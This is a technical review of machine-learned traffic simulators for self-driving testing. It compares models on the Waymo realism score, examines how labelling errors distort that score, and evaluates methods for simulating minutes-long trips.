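The top five models in the table score within 0.0018 of each other. RLFTSim is 0.0001 behind SMART-R1, but that gap is not meaningful because each score has a standard error of about 0.0003. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855 in its July 2026 table, which differs from the score here by more than SMART-R1's lead over RLFTSim. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their own model, but only because they assumed perfect traffic-light behaviour for every model so that they could include older entries without that feature.

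The best fine-tuned model in the table scores 0.005 more than SMART, and TrajTok achieves about three quarters of that gain without closed-loop fine-tuning.

### Choosing between movements during the simulation

Some errors come from gaps in the recordings. A car may brake for an obstacle that the recording vehicle's sensors could not see, so in the data the car seems to stop for no reason. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* argues that models learn to make these unexplained stops, which then lead to further errors. Its method, CRAFT, leaves the traffic model unchanged and corrects its choices while the simulation runs.

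The designers first generate several rollouts from each starting scene. A program labels each road user's movement at each step as reasonable or abnormal, using rules about safety, traffic law and physical possibility. A second network, the evaluator, learns to predict these labels. It also learns to rank normal driving above the failure that followed it, and a good rollout above a bad one from the same scene.

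During a simulation, the traffic model proposes $K$ tokens for each road user. The program applies each token, and the evaluator gives the resulting position a score $R_k$ between 0 and 1. The program then adjusts the probabilities and samples:

$$p'(z_k)=\frac{p(z_k)\,e^{\beta R_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(z_j)\,e^{\beta R_j}}$$

Suppose a car can either turn across a cyclist's path or wait. The traffic model gives turning a probability of 0.6 and waiting 0.4, the evaluator scores them 0.2 and 0.9, and $\beta$ is 3. The adjustment raises the probability of waiting from 0.4 to 0.84.

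Scoring every combination of the road users' movements would take too much computation, so CRAFT builds $K$ scenes, each with one proposed movement for every road user, and scores each road user within them. A movement's score therefore depends on what the other road users do in that scene. The designers consider this acceptable because, over half a second or less, a serious failure depends mostly on the road user's own movement.

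CRAFT reduced collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2%. Applying the labelling rules directly to the CAT-K model's proposed movements reduced collisions only from 4.7% to 4.2% and lowered the realism score from 0.7647 to 0.7611. However, the evaluator learns from rules about good driving, so it also steers the model away from mistakes that real drivers make.

### Self-play with a small amount of human data

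In self-play, copies of one network drive all the cars and learn by trial and error, without a recorded path to follow. The network trains on situations that its own driving produces, so its training inputs are similar to those in a rollout. But a reward for reaching a destination safely does not specify how people drive, so cars could learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

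Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, limit this with a second network, the anchor, which they first train to imitate recorded drivers and then freeze. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\right)\right]$$

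The first term comes from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The second is a penalty that grows as the choices of the driving network $\pi_\theta$ differ more from those of the anchor $\tau$. The program computes this penalty in the situations $o$ that the driving network gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes. The anchor also has covariate shift because it learned only from recordings, but the final network drives much better than the anchor, so the reward evidently corrects some of the anchor's errors.

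SPACeR (2025) had used the same idea with SMART as the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that SMART was trained on the full Waymo dataset and took so much compute to run that SPACeR's training was limited to a billion steps. SPACeR's pedestrians and cyclists also followed recorded paths during training, so it is hard to tell how much of the human-like behaviour came from the anchor.

Cornelisse and colleagues used anchors that had learned from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving. Their driving network has only 650,000 parameters and trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They then tested it on 10,000 new scenes in which it controlled the self-driving car and everyone else followed the recording:

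| Model | Realism score | At-fault collisions | Drives completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 0.680 | 2.1% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 0.7% | 96.8% |
| SMART with CAT-K, 52 days of human data | 0.755 | 1.6% | 65.4% |

An at-fault collision is one that the controlled car caused, so collisions where a replayed car hit it from behind don't count. When each model controlled all the road users, 6.1% of them collided under SMART, which had the highest realism score, and 0.2% under the model trained with self-play and 30 minutes of human data.

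SMART's low completion rate should be interpreted with some caution, because the self-play network receives the destination from the recording as an input, while SMART was not designed to take one. A SMART car that turns left where the recorded car turned right counts as a failure, even if it drove well. The realism scores are also not comparable with those on the leaderboard, where SMART with CAT-K scores 0.7846.

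Human data mostly made the cars drive more slowly. They finished their drives in 64 steps on average, compared with 38 without it. The average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the sideways error fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. Collisions also became less severe. Without human data, 23% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles an hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. With it, 2% did.

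Using more than 30 minutes of human data did not raise the realism score above 0.725, and the researchers suspect that the anchor's quality limits it. Even the version without human driving takes its starting positions and destinations from recordings. *TerraZero* (2026) removes this reliance on recordings too, by placing road users at random on the map.

In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate of the networks trained with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The researchers attribute some of these collisions to replayed cars that cut in so sharply that almost no response could have prevented a crash.

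## What the realism score does not measure

SMART had the highest realism score in the self-play comparison, but its road users collided far more often than those of a lower-scoring model. A high score may hide bad driving, or cars that almost never collide may be unrealistic. Cornelisse, one of the researchers behind that comparison, examined the score in detail in the earlier essay on human-likeness. There, Cornelisse asks whether a single number can show that a driving policy behaves like a person, which Cornelisse takes to mean blending in with human traffic. The essay is mainly about policies that drive a car to a given destination, but a footnote extends many of its objections to simulated agents.

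To get reference points, Cornelisse picked scenes whose recordings contain no collisions or road departures. Copies of the recordings scored 0.820. A random policy still scored 0.454, although its cars were on average about 27 metres from their recorded positions. Useful scores on these scenes therefore span only about 0.37.

### Half the weight on two yes-or-no features

Cornelisse argues that collisions and road departures dominate the score because, though rare, they make up half of it. Montali and colleagues weighted them heavily to promote safety, but the score measures how closely the simulation matches the recording, so the extra weight promotes safety only where the recorded road user was safe. If the recorded car collided, the extra weight increases the reward for colliding.

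Each feature also has only one value per rollout. This is why one artificial collision in each of the 32 copies of the recording lowered the score by 0.25 in Cornelisse's test, while by the formula, collisions at every step of a single copy would lower it by about 0.008. Cornelisse objects that a car that collides once is very different from one that collides ten times in the same period.

This is a fairly minor problem for a simulator, because the rest of the eight seconds is of little use once two simulated cars have crashed, and a tester mainly wants to know how many runs contain a crash. Ignoring the severity of crashes is a more serious problem. In the later self-play study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the worst at-fault collision changed a car's speed by 14.8 metres a second for the model without human data, and by 7.4 for the model with it. WOSAC's collision feature would give both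 collisions the same value as a minor scrape.

### Collisions that exist only in the labels

Cornelisse then checked 5,000 randomly chosen training scenes and found that 4.2% of the recorded paths had at least one collision and 16.3% had at least one road departure. The count covered only the road users that the dataset marks for prediction, which tend to have cleaner labels, so the rates for all road users would probably be higher.

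Cornelisse attributes these collisions and road departures to labelling errors. This is almost certainly right for collisions, because if 4.2% of nine-second paths really ended in a crash, each road user would crash about once every three and a half minutes. It is less certain for road departures, since drivers do cut corners and mount kerbs, and a map may leave out a driveway. Cornelisse did not separate the real departures from the false ones.

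The next experiment compared two imaginary policies on 5,000 training scenes. One copied the recorded paths exactly, including the apparent mistakes. The other, which Cornelisse calls superhuman, copied the same paths with every collision and road departure deleted. The superhuman policy scored 0.72, far below the first, and would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. That rank is approximate, because the leaderboard uses different scenes and has a traffic-light feature that this version of the score lacks.

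The score falls so far because of the geometric mean. Suppose a scene has five scored road users and the label for one of them contains a false collision. If no rollout reproduces that collision, the recorded outcome gets its probability only from the smoothing constant. With Emerge Lab's constant of 0.001, the collision feature for the whole scene drops from 1 to 0.13.

A simulator can therefore gain by colliding now and then. Let $p$ be the chance that a recorded path contains a false collision, $q$ the chance that a simulated one contains a collision, and $n$ the number of scored road users. If false collisions strike at random, the expected value of the feature is

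$$\mathbb E[m]=\left[(1-p)(1-q)^{1/n}+p\,q^{1/n}\right]^{n}$$

With $p=0.042$ and $n=5$, this gives:

| Rollouts in which each road user collides | Scene with clean labels | Scene with one false collision | Average over scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| 1 of 32 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| 8 of 32 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The simulator that occasionally produces collisions scores about 0.04 higher on this feature than the one that never does, and about 0.01 higher on the total. The difference in total score is small, but the five best models in the previous section's leaderboard table are within 0.002 of each other.

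Real labelling errors are probably less random than this, which weakens the objection. Two cars parked close together may have overlapping boxes from the start. A simulated car that stays parked will overlap its neighbour in all 32 rollouts, match the recording, and lose no points. The superhuman policy could not benefit from this because Cornelisse kept the paths and set the collision and off-road indicators to zero by hand. In a real simulator, overlapping boxes would count as a collision, so 0.72 probably overstates how much a careful simulator would lose.

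The off-road figures fit this explanation. Ahmadi and colleagues found that 15.14% of scored road users left the road in SMART's simulations, close to the 16.3% that Cornelisse found in the recordings. The comparison is rough because the scenes and scoring code differ, but much of SMART's apparent off-road driving may come from accurately copying recorded cars that the map places off the road.

### Should simulated drivers make mistakes?

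Whether the superhuman policy would make an ideal simulated agent, as Cornelisse says, depends on how it is used. A policy that drives like a person and never errs would be excellent software for a self-driving car. But if it controlled the surrounding traffic in a test, the tested vehicle would never have to deal with a driver who drifts out of their lane while looking at a phone.

Montali and colleagues want simulators to match the full distribution of real driving, including mistakes. Several entrants in the 2023 challenge took steps to avoid collisions. MTR+++ searched for combinations of predicted paths that did not collide, and CAD discarded futures with collisions and sampled again. Montali and colleagues accept that people prefer simulations without crashes, but say that removing crashes could amount to "trimming the tail" of the distribution. Real drivers are sometimes distracted,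 and bad driving software should sometimes crash into simulated cars.

Pruning sampled futures that contain collisions can also hide the tested vehicle's own faults. If its software runs a red light and hits a crossing car in most sampled futures, the program will discard those futures and keep sampling until the crossing car happens to slow down. The software will then appear to have driven safely.

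This answer is right about what a simulator should do, but it doesn't justify the collision feature. Matching the distribution makes sense only if the recordings show it, and Montali and colleagues themselves say that WOMD has few examples from the tail. If almost all the recorded collisions are false, the feature compares simulated crashes with errors in the boxes. A simulator whose drivers crashed as often as real ones would then score nearly the same as one whose drivers never crashed.

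Better data would help more than a new formula. Montali and colleagues suggest searching real driving data for more crashes and close calls, or generating difficult starting scenes. Another option is to score collisions only where the labels are clean. The recorded outcome in those cases is always "no collision", so the existing feature would simply penalize crashes.

### Timing, bin edges and the single recording

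Cornelisse argues that pooling all the time steps of a rollout discards too much information. A car that accelerates hard at the start can score the same as one that does so briefly at the end. If a recording contains a single false collision early on, a policy that collides at every step scores higher than one that never collides.

Reaction time is a clearer example of the information that pooling loses. Suppose the car ahead brakes, and a simulated driver responds after two seconds instead of half a second. The driver's speeds over the eight seconds may be nearly the same values in a different order, so the speed feature hardly changes. The delay can affect the score only indirectly, by shrinking the gap to the car ahead. A metric could measure the delay between one car's braking and the next car's directly, without requiring either car to brake at the recorded time.

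The estimated probabilities also jump at the edges of histogram bins. Suppose a simulated car stays 4.9 metres from its neighbour in every rollout, and one bin ends at 5 metres. If the recorded gap was 4.8 metres, the simulation was wrong by 10 centimetres and the recorded gap gets a probability of almost 1. A recorded gap of 5.1 metres, which makes the error 20 centimetres, falls in an empty bin and gets a probability of about 0.00004 with the smoothing constant of 0.1. Cornelisse found jumps of this kind in the recorded distances between road users, but was not certain how much they affect final scores. Most simulators vary their rollouts, which spreads the values over several bins and should reduce the effect.

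Cornelisse also objects that the score uses one recorded future to represent all the reasonable ones. As the junction example showed, this matters little when the score is an average over many scenes. It is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know why one scene scored badly.

### What happens when the score becomes the reward

When the realism score is the reward in reinforcement fine-tuning, the model gains reward for reproducing false collisions in the recordings. Suppose a scene has one scored car, its recording contains a false collision, and one of four rollouts collides. Under the leave-one-out method of Ahmadi and colleagues, the colliding rollout gets a reward of about +0.06 from the collision feature, because without it the set would give the recorded outcome almost no probability. Each of the three safe rollouts gets about −0.02.

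Clean labels are far more common than false collisions, so training on the realism score can still help overall. The realism reward lowered SMART's collision rate to 4.53%, which is still above the 4.2% that Cornelisse found in recordings, so the reduction was probably still an improvement.

Penalizing collisions and road departures directly made departures rarer, but on the full validation set it also lowered the score for the map features from 0.9167 to 0.9117 and the total from 0.7804 to 0.7786. These drops would be expected if the recordings contain false departures that the simulator now reproduces less often. The penalty may also have pushed cars to unnatural positions within the road, in which case the lower map score would reflect less realistic driving.

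The results of *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* suggest that labelling noise does not fully explain the drop in realism score when rules about safe driving are applied directly to the CAT-K model. The largest drop (from 0.4588 to 0.4508) was in the motion features, which false collisions do not directly affect. The rules must have changed how the cars moved as well as how often they crashed.

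A higher score can also come with a worse fit on another measure. In *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, the reinforcement stage barely raised the score, while the distance from the recording to the closest rollout grew from 1.398 to 1.422 metres. When the penalty for departing from the original model was ten times weaker, the score fell slightly, to 0.7732, even though it was the training reward.

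Cornelisse believes that beyond a certain point, improving the score means fitting the labelling noise, but does not show where that point lies. Finding it would require rescoring the leading models on scenes with corrected labels and checking whether their ranking changed.

### Proposed replacements

Cornelisse would separate safety from human-likeness by treating collisions and road departures in ordinary driving as hard limits and scoring the rest for realism. Cornelisse also recommends smoothing the histograms, accounting for timing, and dividing each score by the score a copy of the recording gets on the same scenes. The division would make results on different sets of scenes easier to compare, but it would not remove the noise.

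Hard limits also have drawbacks. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), which Cornelisse co-wrote, prefers WOSAC's score to nuPlan's measures because nuPlan mostly checks whether a car meets fixed thresholds, while WOSAC compares distributions of behaviour. Several recent studies therefore report safety measures alongside the realism score. Cornelisse and colleagues add at-fault collisions and the change in speed on impact. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* emphasizes the share of scenes in which every road user moves validly. This share is easy to interpret but does not measure whether valid scenes occur in realistic proportions.

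Other proposals change which road users are scored. WOSAC scores only the tested vehicle and up to eight others that the dataset marks, so unrealistic driving by any other simulated car does not directly affect the score. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* reports collisions, road departures and traffic violations for every moving road user, per road user and per scene.

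*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) also scores the road users whose presence directly affects the tested vehicle, since the marked group sometimes leaves them out. In tests of the TrafficBots V1.5 model on 4,393 validation scenes, a scene's score for the marked group was a poor guide to its score for these more important road users.

Their second proposal is to simulate each scene twice. In the first run the model moves everyone, and in the second the tested vehicle follows its recorded path while the model moves the others. The measure is the change in the realism score $\mathcal M$ for scene $i$:

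$$\Delta\mathcal M_i=\mathcal M_i-\hat{\mathcal M}_i$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal M}_i$ is the score from the second run. A large positive value means that the simulation got worse when the model no longer controlled one of the cars. In one example, the tested vehicle stopped for a yellow light, as it had in the recording, and the simulated car behind ran into it. In the run where the model controlled both cars, the tested vehicle drove through the junction without slowing, so the two cars did not collide.

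Schofield and colleagues count a scene as a failure if its score drops by more than 0.05, either with the tested vehicle included in the scoring or without it. For the standard group, 16.7% of scenes failed, and adding the road users that affect the tested vehicle raised this to 24.8%. Some of these failures are probably due to chance. With the tested vehicle left out of the scoring, the standard group's score changed by more than 0.05 in 14% of scenes, falling in 7.6% and rising in 6.4%. Schofield and colleagues attribute the rises to a tested vehicle that had confused the others in the first run, but random differences between two sets of rollouts would also produce changes in both directions. Running the model twice under identical conditions would show how much of the change is noise.

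## Simulating a whole trip across a city

The realism score covers eight seconds of traffic, while a taxi ride takes many minutes. A car driving at 10 metres a second covers about 90 metres in a nine-second clip and 600 metres in a minute. After a minute it has passed most of the road users in the original scene, and a model that can only move those road users leaves the car on empty streets. *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation* (Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl, 2025) shows this happening in 30-second runs of the token model SMART. In one scene, most road users had left the area after 18 seconds and no new ones had replaced them.

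A simulator of whole trips has to add road users to the streets ahead and remove the ones left behind. It has to let people disappear behind a parked van and reappear, and change the traffic lights at junctions that the recording vehicle never reached. It may have to do all this within seconds if the tested vehicle turns where the recording vehicle went straight.

Developers want to simulate whole trips because a few seconds of driving cannot show some of what they care about. Tan and colleagues at Waymo list travel time compared with a human driver's, the quality of pick-ups and drop-offs, and encounters with emergency vehicles. Rule-based simulators can already run for a whole trip by using hand-written rules to add vehicles. MetaDrive, for example, starts cars at random points on the map and reuses any that stray too far from the tested vehicle.

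### A column for presence

In 2025 Tan and colleagues extended the diffusion model SceneDiffuser into SceneDiffuser++, which learns from recordings how road users enter and leave the scene. SceneDiffuser copies from the recording which road users are present, so it has nothing to copy once the recording ends. SceneDiffuser++ generates presence, which it calls validity, as one more feature in its table of road users and time steps. A road user is valid at a time step if the vehicle's sensors detect it.

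This one feature covers several kinds of event. A car that turns into the street becomes valid, and a car that drops out of range becomes invalid. A cyclist who passes behind a truck briefly becomes invalid.

The usual 9.1-second WOMD clips contain plenty of these events, so Tan and colleagues could train on those clips and then run the model for minutes by replanning repeatedly. WOMD's maps only cover what the recording vehicle could reach within the clip, so they asked the dataset's creators for larger ones, which include everything within a kilometre of the vehicle's path.

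The table has 128 rows, but a long trip can involve many more road users. A new road user can take over a row once the previous one has been gone for longer than the stretch of past that the model receives. Likewise, if a pedestrian is hidden behind a bus for longer than that stretch, the next plan starts with no record of them, and the model may generate somebody else or nobody. The model is therefore a weak test of whether driving software keeps track of people it can no longer see.

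### Training on road users who are not there

An absent car has no position, but the table must have a number in every cell. Tan and colleagues found that filling the empty cells with zeros and training as usual was unstable. SceneDiffuser++ measures positions from the tested vehicle, so zero is the tested vehicle's own position. A car that disappears 40 metres ahead would therefore jump from 0.5 to 0 in a tenth of a second, and the network would have to reproduce such jumps as well as smooth paths.

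Leaving the empty cells out of the loss doesn't work either, because the network can then output any number there without a penalty. During generation, each output becomes part of the input to the next denoising step, so the input soon contains values unlike anything in the training data.

SceneDiffuser++ combines parts of both ideas. In training, the program fills the empty cells with zeros before it adds noise, but it does not penalize the network for what it outputs there:

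$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\left\lVert w\odot\left(\hat v_\theta-v_t\right)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $v_t$ is the same training target as in SceneDiffuser. The table $w$ contains 0 for every feature of an absent road user except validity, and 1 everywhere else. The network therefore learns to mark a road user as absent without having to learn a position for it.

During generation, the empty cells have to look as they did in training, which means close to zero plus noise. At each denoising step the program takes the network's estimate $\hat a$ of validity, which is 1 for present and −1 for absent, and multiplies the road user's other features by the corresponding number between 0 and 1:

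$$\hat x\leftarrow \hat m\,\hat x,\qquad \hat m=\frac{\mathrm{clip}(\hat a,-1,1)+1}{2}$$

Tan and colleagues call this soft clipping. Suppose the network places a car 40 metres ahead, encoded as 0.5, with $\hat a=0.6$. Then $\hat m$ is 0.8, and the value shrinks to 0.4, or 32 metres. If later steps raise the network's confidence that the car exists, $\hat m$ approaches 1 and the value stops shrinking. If that confidence falls, every feature goes to zero, as it would for an absent car in training.

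### Generating the traffic lights

SceneDiffuser++ keeps a second table for traffic lights, with each light's validity, position and state at every time step. The states include "unknown", for a light that the vehicle can locate but not read. The network converts the rows of both tables into vectors of the same length and stacks them, so attention connects cars with lights as well as with each other. It separates the two again at the end. Tan and colleagues found that, without traffic lights, SceneDiffuser's tested vehicle got stuck at its first junction.

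However, Liang points out that the recordings nearly always lack the state of the traffic lights for crossing traffic, because the cameras capture only the lights that face the recording vehicle's own approach. The training data therefore shows many cars stopping and starting at junctions with nothing to explain why.

Joint generation could also hide mistakes made by the software being tested. In recordings, a car that crosses the stop line at speed nearly always has a green light. If the tested vehicle's software is about to run a red light, the model could treat the vehicle's speed as evidence that the light is turning green, and the simulation would not show the mistake.

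Tan and colleagues compared how often traffic lights changed from each state to each other state in the simulation and in the recordings. The frequencies were very close, which shows that simulated lights turn from yellow to red and not the other way round. The comparison left out steps at which a light stayed the same, so it does not measure how long lights stay red. It also does not cover whether crossing streets get green at the same time.

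### Comparing a simulated minute with short recordings

A minute into a simulation, the simulated road users no longer correspond to the recorded ones, so WOSAC's score does not apply. Tan and colleagues instead slide a window as long as a recording through each simulated run. In each window they count, for example, how many road users entered. They collect these counts from all the simulated scenes into one histogram $P$, collect the counts from the recordings into another, $Q$, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

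$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 1 for histograms with no bin in common. (Some of the published values are above 0.69, the maximum with natural logarithms.) If 90% of recordings contain at least one arrival and a simulator never adds anyone, the divergence with two bins, "no arrivals" and "some arrivals", is 0.76.

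The table gives results for 60-second runs in which IDM, the car-following formula, drove the tested vehicle. Three models moved the rest of the traffic, replanning every four seconds. Lower values are better.

| Quantity compared with recordings | IDM | SceneDiffuser | SceneDiffuser++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users present | 0.403 | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Road users entering | 0.636 | 0.703 | 0.195 |
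| Road users leaving | 0.513 | 0.577 | 0.206 |
| Distance at which they enter | 0.378 | 0.383 | 0.162 |
| Distance at which they leave | 0.525 | 0.330 | 0.155 |
| Average speed | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.591 |
| Share of road users off the road | 0.358 | 0.277 | 0.243 |
| Share of road users that collide | 0.365 | 0.378 | 0.436 |

SceneDiffuser++ does far better than the other two models on everything to do with arrivals and departures, as expected, since they cannot add road users. SceneDiffuser also has to keep every road user within the tested vehicle's sight because it assumes they all stay present. Tan and colleagues found that its cars tended to come to a standstill as a result.

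SceneDiffuser++ scores worst of the three models on collisions, including when either of the diffusion models drives the tested vehicle. Its score of 0.436 means that the share of colliding road users varied from scene to scene less realistically than in the other models, not that 43.6% of road users collided. Tan and colleagues attribute this to how the model adds cars. It plans arrivals for the next four seconds without knowing where the tested vehicle will go, so it can put a car in the vehicle's path. In the other two models, road users continue along routes that were safe when the simulation started, and no new ones appear for them to hit.

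The paper also describes SceneDiffuser++ as worse on off-road driving because it fills parking lots with parked cars, but the reported figures only partly support this. SceneDiffuser++ traffic came closest to the recordings when either IDM or SceneDiffuser++ drove the tested vehicle, and second closest, behind IDM traffic, when SceneDiffuser drove it.

The paper's combined scores are less useful than the individual columns. The same 60-second simulation, with SceneDiffuser++ in both roles, has a combined score of 0.242 in one table and 0.205 in another, even though the individual columns match.

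All of these figures compare a full minute of simulated traffic with WOMD's nine-second clips, which overrepresent busy moments. A simulator that produced ordinary traffic in its last 30 seconds could therefore score worse than one that kept producing busy junctions. Comparing simulations with recordings of whole trips would avoid this.

The comparison between ways of clipping shows how hard it is to get both arrivals and collisions right. These results are for SceneDiffuser++ in both roles:

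| What the program does with the estimated validity | Road users entering | Share that collide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (trained with zeros in the empty cells) | 0.204 | 0.670 |
| Soft clipping | 0.212 | 0.419 |
| Rounds it to present or absent | 0.478 | 0.260 |
| Rounds it, and sets the features of absent road users to zero | 0.651 | 0.283 |

Training with zeros and no clipping matched the number of arrivals slightly better than soft clipping did, but its collisions were much further from the recordings. Rounding matched collisions better than soft clipping but arrivals worse, probably because it decides whether a car exists too early, at steps where the table is still mostly noise. Soft clipping fell between the other two on both measures.

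### Replanning more often, and running for longer

If the collisions come from plans that the tested vehicle has since made obsolete, replanning more often should reduce them. Tan and colleagues varied the interval between plans, again with SceneDiffuser++ in both roles:

| New plan every | Road users entering | Distance at which they enter | Share that collide | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
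| 1 second | 0.231 | 0.095 | 0.312 | 0.268 |
| 2 seconds | 0.221 | 0.091 | 0.370 | 0.287 |
| 4 seconds | 0.212 | 0.118 | 0.419 | 0.306 |
| 8 seconds | 0.185 | 0.152 | 0.448 | 0.320 |

The collision score improves by 30% between the longest and the shortest replanning interval, but the number of arrivals gets worse. Tan and colleagues explain that with a one-second interval the program discards most of each plan, including any cars due to arrive later in it. But a model with the right arrival rate at every moment of its plan would add the same number of cars at any interval, so the trend suggests that the rate is wrong near the start of each plan. Shorter intervals do make the distances at which road users enter more realistic.

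Short intervals also take more computation. With 32 denoising steps per plan, a minute of traffic takes 480 network calls at the four-second interval and 1,920 at the one-second interval. Testers still have a strong reason to use the shorter interval, because with the longer one the car behind may take up to four seconds to respond to the tested vehicle's braking.

Realism also declines with the length of the run. These results are for the four-second interval:

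| Length of run | Road users present | Road users entering | Distance at which they enter | Share that collide | Light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.253 | 0.195 | 0.120 | 0.413 | 0.158 |
| 60 seconds | 0.305 | 0.212 | 0.118 | 0.419 | 0.163 |
| 120 seconds | 0.346 | 0.227 | 0.120 | 0.417 | 0.172 |
| 300 seconds | 0.402 | 0.276 | 0.125 | 0.410 | 0.224 |

The number of road users in the simulation drifts away from the number in the recordings, while the distance at which they appear hardly changes. Tan and colleagues infer that compounding error affects when the model adds road users more than where it puts them. Collisions do not get worse with time, but they already differ greatly from the recordings after 30 seconds.

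Each figure is an average over the whole run, and the later part is worse than the average. For the number of road users present, the averages of 0.346 over two minutes and 0.402 over five imply roughly 0.44 for the last three minutes. IDM, which never adds or removes road users, scored 0.397 over one minute with the same driver. After a few minutes, SceneDiffuser++ may therefore be no better than IDM at keeping the right number of road users on the street, although its arrivals and departures remain much more realistic.

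### Adding cars as tokens

InfGen, the model that Yang and colleagues built at the University of Texas at Austin, adds road users to a token model. It combines SMART's movement tokens with four control tokens, for adding a road user, keeping one, removing one, and going on to the next round of movement. Every half second, the program does the following:

1. Each road user picks a movement token and a token for "keep" or "remove".
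2. The network, looking from the tested vehicle's position, picks either "add" or "begin motion".
3. After "add", it picks a position for the new road user from a grid of 3-metre cells within 75 metres of the tested vehicle. It then picks a heading, a size and a type, and the program returns to step 2.
4. After "begin motion", the next half second starts.

If $A_t$ is the set of road users after they have moved and $A'_t$ the set after additions and removals, the model is

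$$p=\prod_t p_{\text{motion}}\left(A_{t+1}\mid \mathcal M,A'_{0:t}\right)\,p_{\text{scene}}\left(A'_{t+1}\mid \mathcal M,A_{t+1}\right)$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the map. Each new road user depends on those added before it, which helps to keep two new cars out of the same space. Because the choice to add somebody comes every half second, it can take account of where the tested vehicle has just gone, whereas SceneDiffuser++ commits itself for the length of its replanning interval. None of InfGen's tokens describes a traffic light, though.

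Removals are rare, so Yang and colleagues give a removal nine times the weight of a "keep" in the training loss. This makes the network less likely to ignore removals, but also distorts its predicted probabilities. If 2% of road users in some situation really leave within half a second, the weighted loss is lowest when the network predicts about 16%. Sampling directly from these probabilities would remove road users too early.

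Yang and colleagues tested InfGen in 30-second runs. They adapted the realism score by comparing each simulated road user with the distribution of behaviour in the whole validation set, and they added four features for arrivals and departures. SMART and CAT-K, the version of SMART fine-tuned on its own rollouts, cannot add anyone. For these two models, the researchers counted a road user as arriving when it came within a set distance of the tested vehicle, and chose the distance that gave the models their best score. Higher is better:

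| Feature | SMART | CAT-K | InfGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number arriving | 0.571 | 0.584 | 0.627 |
| Number leaving | 0.496 | 0.523 | 0.564 |
| Distance of arrival | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.317 |
| Distance of departure | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.309 |
| Map features | 0.810 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| Total | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.661 |

InfGen comes closer to real traffic on how many road users arrive and leave, but it does worse than a fixed circle on where they do so. It leads CAT-K by 0.002 in the total score, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that it significantly outperforms all other methods. Its advantage is clearer in their count of road users, where InfGen was off by 8.1 on average and the other two methods by about 12. The other two methods' error also grew twice as fast over the 30 seconds.

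The most instructive test switched off all additions and removals of road users. The three models scored almost the same, between 0.732 and 0.743, although their simulated streets were emptying. Features such as speed and collisions describe only the road users present, so a simulator can keep a good score while the traffic around the tested vehicle disappears.

InfGen sometimes places cars on the edge of the road, which Yang and colleagues suggest may explain its lower map score. Its grid may contribute, since the 3-metre cells are nearly as wide as a lane. New cars also sometimes stand still in a driving lane and hold up the traffic behind them. The researchers did not test trips longer than five minutes, because even in 30 seconds the tested vehicle often drove off the edge of WOMD's ordinary maps.

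### A rule-based simulator over the same minute

Rule-based simulators should have an advantage in long runs, since a simulated driver that follows a formula cannot drift away from its training data. Liang tested this with SUMO, which has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters in this setup. A converter turns WOMD's maps into SUMO's network of roads and junctions, and a random search that favours main roads gives every car a route.

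Over eight seconds, under WOSAC's 2024 rules, SUMO scored 0.653 and SMART 0.751. SUMO was behind SMART on motion, interaction and map features alike, though it narrowly beat TrafficBots V1.5, an older learned simulator, on interaction. Its closest rollout was on average 5.8 metres from the recording, against 1.5 metres for SMART. Liang then ran all three for 60 seconds:

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
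|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.0047 | 0.0073 |
| SMART | 0.0035 | 0.0206 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.2507 | 0.1526 |

Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long runs than representative learned simulators. The figures support this for TrafficBots but are mixed for SMART. SMART's off-road rate is nearly three times SUMO's, while SUMO's collision rate is a third higher than SMART's. SUMO's off-road rate is low largely because its cars can only drive on the road network. Most cars that do not fit on the network, such as those in parking lots, stay stationary after conversion.

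The collision rates are hard to interpret without a rate for real traffic. They also seem to be defined differently from the rates in other studies. Ahmadi and colleagues measured a collision rate of 5.67% for SMART over eight seconds, so 0.35% over 60 seconds cannot be the same quantity. It may be a share of time steps. Some of SMART's apparent safety could also come from streets emptying during the simulation, which Yang and colleagues observed in its 30-second runs.

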